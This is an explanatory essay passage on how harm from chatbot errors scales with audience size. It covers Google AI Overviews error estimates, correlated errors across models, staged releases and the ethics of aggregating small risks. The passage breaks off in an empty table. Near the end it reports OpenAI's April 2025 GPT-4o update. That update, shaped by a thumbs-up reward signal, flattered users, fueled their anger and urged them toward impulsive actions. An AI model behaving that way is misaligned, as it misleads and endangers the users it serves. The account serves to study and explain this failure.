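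The factors have to describe the same answers. Severity, for example, is the average loss from wrong answers that people act on, which may be very different from what is at stake in a typical question. Suppose a chatbot answers 9,900 trivia questions and 100 questions about medicines. It gets 9% of the trivia questions wrong, at one cent per error, and 2% of the medical questions wrong, at $100 per error. If people act on every answer, the trivia errors cost about $9 and the two medical errors cost $200. The overall error rate, close to 9%, is almost no help in estimating the harm. A developer that expects new users to ask different questions therefore can't estimate the new harm by multiplying the current harm by the growth in users.

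### Wrong answers in AI Overviews

Outsiders have estimated some factors of the formula for Google's AI Overviews. The start-up Oumi tested the summaries for the New York Times using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 factual questions. Webb (2026) explains in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and had GPT-5 compare it with the known answer. According to Search Engine Land, Oumi found 91% correct in February 2026, up from 85% in October 2025.

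The newspaper combined this 9% error rate with Google's more than five trillion searches a year and concluded that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour (quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*). Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But this calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, and many don't.

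Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found an AI Overview on only 13.7% of the searches they tried. At that rate, the total falls to about 7 million false summaries an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, reports up to 225 billion a year, or 26 million an hour, which is consistent with overviews appearing on about half of all searches. The table shows how much the total depends on the assumptions. The 2% column is hypothetical and is included in case ordinary searches are much easier than SimpleQA.

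| Searches that show an overview | Wrong answers an hour at a 15% error rate | At 9% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86 million | 51 million | 11 million |
| Half | 43 million | 26 million | 6 million |
| 13.7% | 12 million | 7 million | 1.6 million |

Even the smallest of these totals is large, but none of them is a count of harms.

SimpleQA questions are unlike ordinary searches. The Decoder explains that at least one AI model failed each question in a preliminary screening, so a high error rate is partly built in. Many real searches only look for a website or a football score. Oumi also left out overviews whose cited passages it couldn't find, and Webb's breakdown of the February results covers 1,609 questions. On the 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds, the error rate fell from 11% to 6%, lower than the headline figure each time.

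Google told the Times that the test had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. It prefers a smaller set of questions that its own staff have checked. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. That is a fair answer to the complaint about wrong answers, but not to the one about what people search for, since the checked set consists of the same kind of question.

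Finally, people don't act on most trivia. One overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, which matters to hardly anyone except someone writing a guidebook. Xu and colleagues say they measured the overviews' content and citations, but not what users do with them, so the last two factors of the formula are unknown for AI Overviews. If people act on one in ten of the 7 million wrong answers an hour, that makes 700,000 an hour. If they act on one in a thousand, it makes 7,000. This uncertainty is much larger than the uncertainty about how often overviews appear.

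### Claims that the cited pages don't support

Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of artificial questions by using real searches. For 40 days in March and April 2026, they collected queries trending on Google in the United States. They entered 55,393 of them, each from a fresh browser, and got 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into single factual claims and compared each claim with the full text of the pages that the overview cited. Two people checked a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with 98.

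Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support:

- The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims.
- A cited page contradicted 2.7%.
- The cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, one overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket site that none of its sources mentioned. Other claims seemed unsupported because of the researchers' method. Weather forecasts had often changed by the time the researchers saved the cited page, so only 48% of claims about weather and climate seemed to have support. The researchers also couldn't read social media posts. If every doubtful claim that might have come from such a post did come from one, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

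An overview can also faithfully repeat a page that is wrong, so the 11.0% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of false claims. The claims that contradict their sources are the most worrying. According to one overview, the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to its own source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A reader who doesn't open the source can't discover the contradiction.

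Oumi found support for a much smaller share of claims, 67%. It asked harder questions and mostly checked each claim against the passage Google had linked to, not the whole page, so the two figures measure different things.

The 13.7% figure may not hold for typical queries, because the sample consisted of trending queries, about half of them about sports. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries that began with a question word such as "how" or "why", and for 9.5% of the rest. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the topic and rely more on the answer. If so, overviews appear most often to the people least able to catch a mistake. However, support was highest for health, at almost 95% of claims, and errors about health can do a lot of damage.

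### When accuracy improves and use grows

Between Oumi's two rounds, the error rate fell from 15% to 9%, so Google could have shown up to 1.67 times as many overviews (15 ÷ 9) without increasing the number of wrong answers. With any larger increase, the number of wrong answers would have risen even though each answer was more likely to be correct.

Growth in the number of users alone has probably not cancelled out this improvement. Google reported about 2 billion users of AI Overviews in July 2025 and 2.5 billion in June 2026, a rise of a quarter. But if overviews also appeared on a third more searches, the two increases together would cancel out the improvement. ChatGPT's number of users grew by a third between February and early December 2026, so its error rate had to fall by a quarter to keep the number of wrong answers level.

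Better accuracy can also lead users to trust a system more and act on a larger share of its wrong answers. If the error rate falls from 15% to 9% while the share of wrong answers that users act on rises from a fifth to a third, the harm stays the same.

Total harm from a system's errors can rise even when the system is an improvement, because its new users may have been making more mistakes without it. But a developer that reports only its falling error rate has not shown that fewer people are getting hurt.

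### Errors that many people receive together

The formula gives the average outcome, but not how much worse a bad day can be. Suppose a million people each ask one question a day, and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. On average, there will be 10,000 wrong answers a day. If the errors are independent, meaning that one person's error makes nobody else's more likely, the standard deviation (a measure of how much the daily number typically differs from the average) is about 100. Nearly every day will then have between 9,700 and 10,300 errors.

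People who use the same model don't get independent errors. Every copy of the model runs on the same weights, so a false belief about a drug that shows up in one conversation is likely to show up in others. These are correlated errors, and we can measure how strongly any two users' errors go together by a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two users are always right or wrong together. For *N* users who each have a chance *p* of an error,

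variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*],

and the standard deviation is the square root of this. The table uses an error chance of 1%.

| Users | Average number of errors | Standard deviation if errors are independent | Standard deviation if *ρ* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 9,950 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 3,150 | 9.95 million |

If errors are independent, the daily total becomes more predictable relative to its size as the number of users grows, but if the correlation between errors is even 0.01, the total is about as unpredictable with a billion users as with a thousand. For the same reason, an insurer can safely cover a million houses against burglary, but not against flooding if they all stand beside the same river.

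Even a correlation of 0.01 can make some days much worse than others. It would arise, for example, if the system had an error rate of 0.9% on 99 days out of 100 and 10.9% on the other day, perhaps after a faulty update. The system would then make 9,000 errors on most days and 109,000 on the bad day.

Correlation leaves the average number of errors at 10,000 a day. It increases the harm only if 109,000 errors on one day are worse than the same number spread over many days, which is often the case. Suppose everyone who gets a wrong answer calls a poison helpline that can take 20,000 calls a day. Independent errors would practically never overload it, but on a day with 109,000 errors, 89,000 callers would get no help.

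This is another reason to increase the number of users in steps. If the developer had first given the faulty update to a tenth of its users, there would have been about 19,000 errors on the bad day, and the helpline could have handled them. But this helps only with faults the update introduces. If the previous version makes the same factual error, all users are still exposed to it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), the document Anthropic uses to train the character of its Claude models, says that the model's decisions about how to respond are like policies, because many people send it similar messages. It recommends that the model imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the response that is best for all of them. It also says that some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one user in a million would do harm with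 the answer.

The document applies this exercise to misuse, but it also works for errors. An answer about painkillers may be right for 999 people and dangerous for one who has kidney disease. That answer endangers one person if a thousand users ask, and a thousand people if a million ask. Judging it by the share of users endangered leads to the same conclusion for any audience, because the share is always one in a thousand. Elsewhere, however, the document lists the number of people affected among the things that make a harm weightier.

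Askell and colleagues also give scale as a reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgment, for example when it finds apparent fraud. Claude's errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct than one employee's. They add that if Claude nudged people toward its own views, the effect on society could be far larger than if one person did.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

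Several recent studies suggest that different models often make the same errors. This would limit how much people could reduce shared errors by using different models or by using a second model to check the first.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, then

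both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 1% of false claims would be accepted by both, so the second model would miss a tenth of the first one's errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.26, 3.3% would be accepted by both, and the second model would miss a third of the first one's errors.

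Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.26 between models from different families (lines of models from different developers) and 0.36 between models in the same family. They tested 15 open models on five sets of claims and read the models' judgments from their internal activity. Errors in the models' written answers were about as correlated. Choosing a second model from another family hardly helped. With one way of reading the models, the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. They also cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

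The other studies point the same way:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) | Pairs of models on standard tests and résumés | Models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | Three leading developers' models on 568 forecasting questions | An average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters |
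| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | 15 models on questions about Colombian law | Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time |

In the Colombian study, a majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

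We should discount these numbers somewhat. A multiple-choice test has only a few wrong options, so some agreement is inevitable, and human lawyers may also fall for a well-written trap. The forecasting study included GPT-4o, which is now old. We also can't compare any of these correlations with the 0.01 in the earlier example, because they describe two models answering the same question, while the 0.01 describes two users who may be asking about quite different things.

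Still, more accurate models shared more of their errors, which suggests that progress will leave fewer errors but not more varied ones. Some pairs of models also agreed for no known reason. In the 2025 study, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. When someone checks ChatGPT's answer with Gemini, agreement between the two offers less protection against error than it seems to. Similarly, an applicant rejected by one employer's model may fare no better with the next employer's.

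### Why harm can grow faster than use

Some harms don't happen until enough people have received the same error. Suppose a chatbot tells people in one state that the polls close an hour later than they do, and one user in a hundred misses the vote because of it. The winner finishes 5,000 votes ahead. If the chatbot has 100,000 users in the state, 1,000 people miss the vote, which is too few to change the result. If it has a million users, 10,000 people miss the vote, and the error changes the result if more than three-quarters of them would have voted for the losing candidate.

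Use also surges around major events. On April 2, 2026, the day Artemis II launched, Xu and colleagues' sample contained almost twice as many trending searches as on an average day, and 32% of them produced an overview. That was more than four times the usual number of overviews. Not every busy day was like this, and a mistake about a space launch is mostly harmless, but Xu and colleagues point out that a similar surge during an election or an epidemic could be more serious.

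A popular system can also weaken the sources that would have corrected its errors. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%, and another study that attributes a 15% fall in English Wikipedia's article traffic to AI Overviews. Suppose half of the people who get a wrong answer would open another page, and half of those would notice the mistake. Out of 1,000 people who get a wrong answer, 750 would stay misled. If 38% fewer of them opened another page, 845 would stay misled.

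That change alone would leave harm proportional to use, because it affects each user equally however many there are. Harm grows faster than use when the lost traffic puts publishers out of business, which only a widely used system can do. The travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic when the overviews arrived. One blog is weak evidence of a general decline, and it may have had other troubles. But Xu and colleagues describe a plausible cycle in which publishers with less income do less original reporting, and the overviews then rely more on social media posts and become less accurate. So far, the overviews still draw on fairly credible sources, which on average score higher for credibility than the full first page of search results but slightly lower than its top three links.

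False answers can also return to the web. The overview with the wrong date for the Bob Marley Museum drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that contradicted one another. If a reader copies the date into another blog, the next overview has one more source for 1987. Suppose each wrong answer leads on average to *r* further ones. If *r* is below 1, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times the original number, so it is a quarter larger if *r* is 0.2 and twice as large if *r* is 0.5. If *r* reaches 1, the error keeps spreading until somebody corrects it. Harm would still be proportional to use if *r* were constant, but *r* probably rises with use, because AI-written text then makes up more of the web. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for AI Overviews, so developers have reason to look for the effect but not yet to assume it is large.

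### What slows the growth of harm

When a system has more users, they find its faults sooner. Suppose a fault appears once in a million answers, one in a hundred people who get the wrong answer reports it, and the developer needs ten reports to recognize the fault and then a day to correct it. About 1,000 people will get the wrong answer before the tenth report, whether that takes months or hours.

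| Answers a day | Time until the tenth report | People who get the wrong answer before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 days | 1,010 |
| 1 billion | 1 day | 2,000 |
| 10 billion | 2.4 hours | 11,000 |

Usage grows a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom, but the number of people who get the wrong answer grows only elevenfold. Most of that growth comes from the day the developer needs to correct the error. A developer with a very large audience therefore has good reason to invest in quick rollback. It could also switch off answers on the affected topic within minutes, then work on a full correction.

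More uses by the same person don't always bring more harm. Someone who asks about a museum five times and gets the same wrong year each time is no worse off than after the first answer. This makes growth in uses per user somewhat less worrying than growth in users, at least for errors of fact. Harm can still build up when a person keeps acting on an error, such as by taking the wrong dose of a medicine every day.

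People also learn to be careful. When Google's AI Overview suggested putting glue on pizza, the mistake became a joke that warned many people who had never seen the answer. A mistake by an obscure chatbot would not have reached them. If use doubles while the share of wrong answers that people act on falls from 10% to 5%, total harm stays the same. But the glue advice was easy to laugh at because it was obviously wrong. People learned from it to distrust absurd answers, which they would hardly have followed anyway, but learned little about wrong but plausible answers, such as an incorrect drug dose.

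Having more users helps errors get discovered sooner only if someone recognizes the errors. An error that nobody recognizes is never reported, and the number of people it misleads keeps rising as more people ask.

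## Whether many small risks add up to a wrong

Suppose using a chatbot for a year gives each person a one-in-ten-million risk of grave harm, such as permanent liver damage because the chatbot gave the wrong dose for a painkiller. If the chatbot has 1,000 users, probably nobody will be harmed, but if it has 100 million, the developer should expect ten victims. Each user's risk is the same in both cases, though, so it isn't obvious that the larger release wrongs anyone.

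| Users | Expected victims | Chance of at least one victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | nearly certain (the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000) |

These figures assume that the harms are independent. Philosophers can accept every number in the table and still disagree about the release.

### Adding up harms and benefits

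Utilitarians judge an act by the total of everyone's gains and losses, so if the chatbot does more good than harm on average, they will prefer 100 million users to 1,000, despite the ten victims.

Developers can't dismiss a risk just because it is small. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, accepted that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But if each of a nuclear reactor's many components had a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing catastrophically, and engineers ignored all such chances, there would soon be a catastrophe. A large number of people or occasions roughly cancels out the smallness of the chance. A developer with 1,000 users could perhaps overlook a one-in-ten-million risk per user, but a developer with 100 million users has to take it into account.

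The main objection to utilitarianism is that it ignores who gains and who loses. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that a large enough advantage to one person can then always justify a disadvantage to another. For example, utilitarianism could allow ten people to lose their health so that 100 million could write emails slightly faster.

Utilitarians can reply that we often accept some deaths in exchange for small benefits to many people. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, estimates very roughly that air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems causes 100 to 330 deaths a year. It is far from obvious that airlines should remove the screens for this reason.

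### Judging by each person's prospects

Contractualists reject this kind of adding. On T. M. Scanlon's account, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each objection to a principle has to come from one person's standpoint, and many weak objections don't combine into a strong one. This account leaves open how strong a person's objection is when they face only a risk of harm.

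Ex ante contractualists discount the harm by its probability, as each person would before the release. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends this view with an example that *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but paralyzes one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, against 8 for the first. Someone choosing for any one of the children would therefore pick the second.

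If the chatbot is a good prospect for one user, it is a good prospect for each of 100 million, and the number of users alone does not affect whether releasing it is permissible. The developer can tell the ten victims that the release was in their interest, as far as anyone could know beforehand. This is a claim about what users could reasonably accept, whether or not they consented.

Rüger objects that ex ante contractualism makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at the one weak box, made of ordinary glass, or at the 25 made of heavy glass. The first option kills the person inside, and the second leaves the people inside with lasting but fairly minor scars. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each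 hostage has only a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. If an unscarred life is worth 10, a scarred life 9.5 and death 0, a shot at the weak box gives every hostage an expected value of 9.62, against 9.52 for the alternative. Ex ante contractualists would then have to let the person in the weak box die, even though the two cases differ only in what you can see.

A developer could be in a similar position. Suppose the ten expected victims all have a rare liver condition. Each would have an overwhelming objection if the developer knew who they were, but while it doesn't know, each user faces only a one-in-ten-million risk. The developer therefore seems better off not finding out.

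Frick has a partial reply. He permits the risk in a similar vaccine case because finding out which children would die would cost more than anyone could reasonably demand. A developer pays for a study of vulnerable users only once, as with a safety check, so a developer with 100 million users has less excuse for not knowing which users are vulnerable than one with 1,000. The reply doesn't help with the hostage case, because nobody can look inside the boxes.

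Frick also concedes that individual prospects aren't all that matters. In another of his examples, a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on reducing 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. He would rescue the trapped miner, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, it would save 20. Frick admits that his theory goes too far in this case, and he counts the much greater loss of life as a separate reason to choose the safety work. Rüger finds this ad hoc, since defenders of a rival theory could add the same reason to theirs.

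### Judging by the people who will suffer harm

Ex post contractualists don't discount the harm if they can foresee that somebody will suffer it. Scanlon took this approach but later changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's paper.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, defends the ex post view with the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. Jeb is one of ten million people who live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris. The expected number of victims is ten, the same as for the chatbot with 100 million users. Jeb loses an arm. Nobody could have known beforehand that he would be the victim, but it was almost certain that someone would be injured. On the ex post view, that person can object to the whole injury, without discounting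 it by the one-in-a-million chance that it would happen to them.

On this view, the size of the audience can decide whether a release is permissible. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when each of *n* people has a risk of about 1/*n*, which for the chatbot means ten million users. The chance of at least one victim at that point is 63%, though he describes it as nearly certain. It reaches 95% at about 30 million users and 99% at about 46 million, so the threshold is not exact.

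Critics say that this would rule out air travel and much else. Endörfer replies that compensation can answer the victim's objection. If $500,000 fully made up for the injury, the developer could release the system to 100 million users and expect to pay $5 million to ten victims. He adds that ex ante contractualists can't explain why the victims should get this money. Before the release, a promise of $500,000 to anyone who suffers the injury is worth five cents to each user. On their view, the developer could instead give every user five cents and owe the victims nothing more, which he calls callous.

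Ex ante contractualists can answer that we all have a duty to help an injured person. But Endörfer points out that if this duty covered the whole loss, ex post contractualists could permit the release too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage. If it covered only emergency care, the victim would still be much worse off.

Money can't compensate someone for dying. Endörfer would still permit an activity that risks killing people if it prevents more deaths than it causes, as when ambulances run red lights. A chatbot that caused ten deaths a year and prevented fifteen could pass this test, but one that caused ten deaths and only saved people time would fail.

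Francis raises a deeper problem. If Bill were the chatbot's only user, his tiny risk would give him only a weak objection. If 100 million other people join, ex post contractualists say that some user has an overwhelming objection, although nobody's risk has grown. Michael Otsuka replies that whoever dies will be a real person. But Bill could also die if he were the only user, and his objection beforehand would still have been weak. It is hard to see why other people's risks should make it stronger.

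The ex post view also gives a strange result when users share the same errors. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model has learned a falsehood that will gravely harm one user in 10,000, and that it is otherwise safe. Each user's risk is still one in ten million, and with 100 million users the expected number of victims is still ten. But there is now a 99.9% chance of no victims and a 0.1% chance of 10,000. If victims can object to the full harm only when it is nearly certain that someone will suffer it, this release is easier to justify than one that harms ten people for unrelated reasons. That seems wrong for the same reason that nuclear engineers shouldn't ignore small chances of disaster. Endörfer leaves open how to treat risks below his threshold, so he could avoid this result by giving unlikely victims more weight.

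### A fair system of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Road traffic is a plausible example, because drivers endanger one another but each gains from being able to drive.

On Hansson's view, a chatbot's growth from 1,000 users to 100 million matters if it changes who gains and who loses, for example if the chatbot now reaches people who already had better advice.

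In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder warns that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict what people may do. The right Hansson proposes is qualified, but how strict it is depends on what counts as the system. If the system is all of modern technology, nearly everyone gains and almost any release is acceptable. If it is one chatbot, a single person who gains nothing could block the release. It seems more reasonable to group risks of the same kind, such as those from automated advice, and ask whether the same people keep losing.

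The risk estimate may also be wrong. Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be a dominant part of the risk. If there is a 1% chance that the chatbot's true risk is one in 10,000, a user should assume a risk of about one in 900,000, 11 times the developer's figure.

### Small harms to very many people

Most false answers do no serious harm. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a museum, and 100 million people each lose only a minute. Together they lose about 190 years, more than two lifetimes.

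Parfit thought it a serious mistake to ignore such losses. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus may delay 1,000 other people by two seconds each, which adds up to more than half an hour. If all commuters dismiss two seconds as trivial, they all spend a long time in traffic. He wrote that common-sense morality "works best in small communities", where someone who does great harm usually leaves another person with a serious complaint. A developer with 100 million users can waste lifetimes of their combined time without giving any one of them a serious complaint.

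Unlike the commuters, who cause their delays together, a single developer can cause the whole loss of 190 years. The closest case in Parfit is a torturer who, acting alone, makes a thousand people's pain worse by an amount too small for them to notice. Parfit was inclined to think the torturer acts wrongly, but knew many people who disagreed. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts Parfit's conclusion about imperceptible effects but finds his main arguments highly questionable, including the claim that pain can lessen without anyone noticing. That dispute doesn't apply to the museum error, because people can notice a lost minute.

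Opponents of adding up small losses reply that no single person has lost 190 years. Rüger quotes C. S. Lewis, who observed that when two people have a toothache, nobody suffers twice the pain. On this view, we should save one person from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a headache. The same view implies that a developer that can fix only one error should fix one that will kill somebody rather than one that wastes a minute of each user's time, however many users there are.

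A strict ban on adding up harms across people is too restrictive, however. If correcting the museum's hours took one engineer a free afternoon, the ban would let the developer leave them wrong, because an afternoon is more than any single user loses. A compromise called partial aggregation lets many smaller harms together outweigh a somewhat graver one, but not a vastly graver one. In Francis's example, sparing a million people one broken leg each matters more than sparing one person two broken legs. The users' lost minutes could then outweigh the engineer's afternoon, but not a death.

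These disagreements matter in practice when a safeguard is slightly inconvenient. Suppose the chatbot's one-in-ten-million risk is a risk of death, and a check that adds one second to every answer would remove it. Someone who asks ten questions a week would wait about nine extra minutes a year. If each victim would lose 50 years of life, the risk shortens each user's life by 2.6 minutes on average. If a second of waiting is as bad as losing a second of life, both utilitarians and ex ante contractualists would drop the check. Ex post contractualists would keep it for 100 million users, because ten people would otherwise die to save everyone else nine minutes. With 1,000 users, they might drop it too. But waiting is probably much less bad than losing that much life. If it is less than about a third as bad, all three groups should keep the check.

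Joe Horton finds it bizarre to put a known person's life ahead of any number of trivial losses, but not the life of someone we can't identify. Francis replies that a person who is certain to die has a powerful complaint, but nobody does when the victim could be anyone. We also let people drive to the pharmacy for aspirin, although this puts pedestrians at a tiny risk of death.

### Bystanders

Frick's vaccine argument doesn't work for bystanders, because the developer can't tell them that the release was in their interest. Under each theory, the risk to them needs another justification.

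| View | When a developer may impose the risk on bystanders |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The total gains exceed the total losses, whoever bears them |
| Ex ante contractualist | A bystander's discounted risk is a smaller burden than a user's loss of the chatbot, and the developer has taken due care |
| Ex post contractualist | A victim is unlikely, will get full compensation, or is outnumbered by people whom the system saves from comparable harm |
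| Hansson | The risk belongs to a fair system from which the bystanders also gain |

Imposing even a very small risk can violate due care. Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer cites, argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if others could get a similar benefit with less risk, for example by adding a check that takes little effort.

A user's risk from their own questions doesn't depend on how many other people use the chatbot, but a bystander's risk often does. Suppose a patient sees four clinicians a year, and each one who uses the chatbot exposes the patient to a one-in-ten-million risk. If all four use it, the patient's risk is four times as high as if only one does. So even ex ante contractualists have to reconsider a release as more people start using the system to make decisions about others.

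Ex post contractualists have to count bystanders as well as users. If 1,000 insurance employees each use a chatbot to assess 10,000 claims, ten million claimants are at risk. A trial with few users can therefore put so many bystanders at risk that harm to at least one of them is foreseeable.

### When the number of users is decisive

Utilitarians will reject a release because of its size only if harm grows faster than benefit, as it may when the same error affects many users. Ex ante contractualists can object only if they have reason to think that someone's own prospects get worse, which is most likely for bystanders. Ex post contractualists can object to size alone if victims are foreseeable, compensation is inadequate and the system doesn't prevent enough comparable harm.

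But on the ex post view, it is hard to decide whose users to count. If 100 developers each released a similar chatbot to a million people, each would have only a 10% chance of harming anyone, but the expected number of victims across all of them would be ten. Parfit would ask whether each release belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Endörfer asks what we can expect from permitting a type of conduct, which also means looking beyond a single company. Either way, a developer can't excuse its release because it has only a small share of the users.

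Ex post contractualists can oppose general release and still permit small trials, as long as developers keep to a fixed limit on users and the trials expose few bystanders. Small trials also involve releasing a chatbot that makes errors, so the same objection could seem to apply to them, but a developer can answer that a trial with a fixed limit is a different type of conduct. It would take 10,000 trials of 1,000 users each before we should expect one victim.

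## What limited releases reveal and how errors are corrected afterwards

Supporters of early release and of staged release both assume that use exposes a system's faults before they do much damage. Philosophers who object to a general release but permit small trials need the same assumption, because a trial puts people at risk for no purpose if the developer learns nothing from it. The assumption is sound for frequent faults that users recognize. Whether it holds for faults that are rare or that users don't recognize depends largely on how long the trial lasts and what the developer measures.

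### How many uses it takes to meet a fault

Suppose a fault appears in a share *p* of all uses, independently from one use to the next. The chance that it never appears in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* times *p* is about 3. So a trial has a 95% chance of meeting the fault at least once if it includes about

*n* = 3 ÷ *p*

uses. For a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses, that is 300,000.

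If the developer released this system to 500 million people and each used it once, about 5,000 would encounter the fault. A trial with 0.1% of those people would produce about five cases, with a 99% chance of at least one.

The same rule limits what a developer can conclude from a trial without faults. After *n* uses without a fault, the developer can be 95% confident only that the fault's frequency is below 3 ÷ *n*. A clean trial with 500,000 uses is compatible with a fault that appears six times in a million, which would mean 3,000 cases among 500 million people but 30 among five million. A clean trial therefore supports a tenfold increase in users much better than a thousandfold one.

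### Faults that nobody reports

The developer learns of the fault only if at least one of the five people who get it in the trial recognizes and reports it. If only one case in 100 leads to a report, the chance that the developer hears about the fault drops from 99% to about 5%. For a 95% chance of a report, the trial would need 30 million uses, and about 300 people would get the fault.

If people report a share *r* of the cases in which a fault affects them, about 3 ÷ *r* people have to be affected before there is a 95% chance of at least one report, however rare the fault is. The developer can reduce this number only by raising *r*. Raising it from one case in a hundred to one in ten cuts the number from about 300 to about 30.

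Paying experts to grade a random 1% of answers has the same effect as a reporting rate of one in 100, except that it also works for faults users never notice. It measures common errors well but is a poor way to find rare ones. A second AI model could read every answer, although it would share some of the first one's mistakes. Suppose it catches half of the faulty answers and wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000. In the trial with 500,000 uses, it would have a 92% chance of catching at least one faulty answer, but the developer would have to find it among about 500 false alarms. A few people could read 500 answers in a week, but a release to 500 million people would produce 500,000 false alarms.

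### What a larger trial adds

Some errors are so common that the developer only needs to learn how common they are. The uncertainty in a measured error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so halving the uncertainty requires four times as many answers and gives people four times as many wrong ones. The table assumes a true error rate of 2% and experts who grade every answer.

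| Answers in the trial | Wrong answers | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | ±0.27 percentage points |
| 40,000 | 800 | ±0.14 |
| 160,000 | 3,200 | ±0.07 |
| 640,000 | 12,800 | ±0.03 |

If the developer decided beforehand to expand only if the error rate was below 3%, the smallest trial is enough. The largest would produce 12,600 more wrong answers and lead to the same decision. If the limit were 2.1%, the developer would need about 75,000 answers, but the decision usually matters less when a system is that close to the limit. The need to learn therefore justifies releasing the system to only as many users as the next decision requires.

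A larger audience can't replace a longer trial. If a system's error rate is unusually high on about one day in 100, a one-day trial with 500 million people would probably miss the problem, however precisely it measured the error rate on an ordinary day. The developer would need to monitor the system for about 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a day with the higher rate.

### The GPT-4o update

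In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. The trial did not stop the faulty update because the users in it liked the fault.

OpenAI trains such updates by having the model write responses, scoring them with several reward signals and adjusting the model toward responses that score well. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

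Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Not all of these behaviors are early errors in the strict sense, but a chatbot that tells someone a reckless plan is sound has given a false answer.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its launch process had no test for it. The company chose to launch based on the positive results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

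| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
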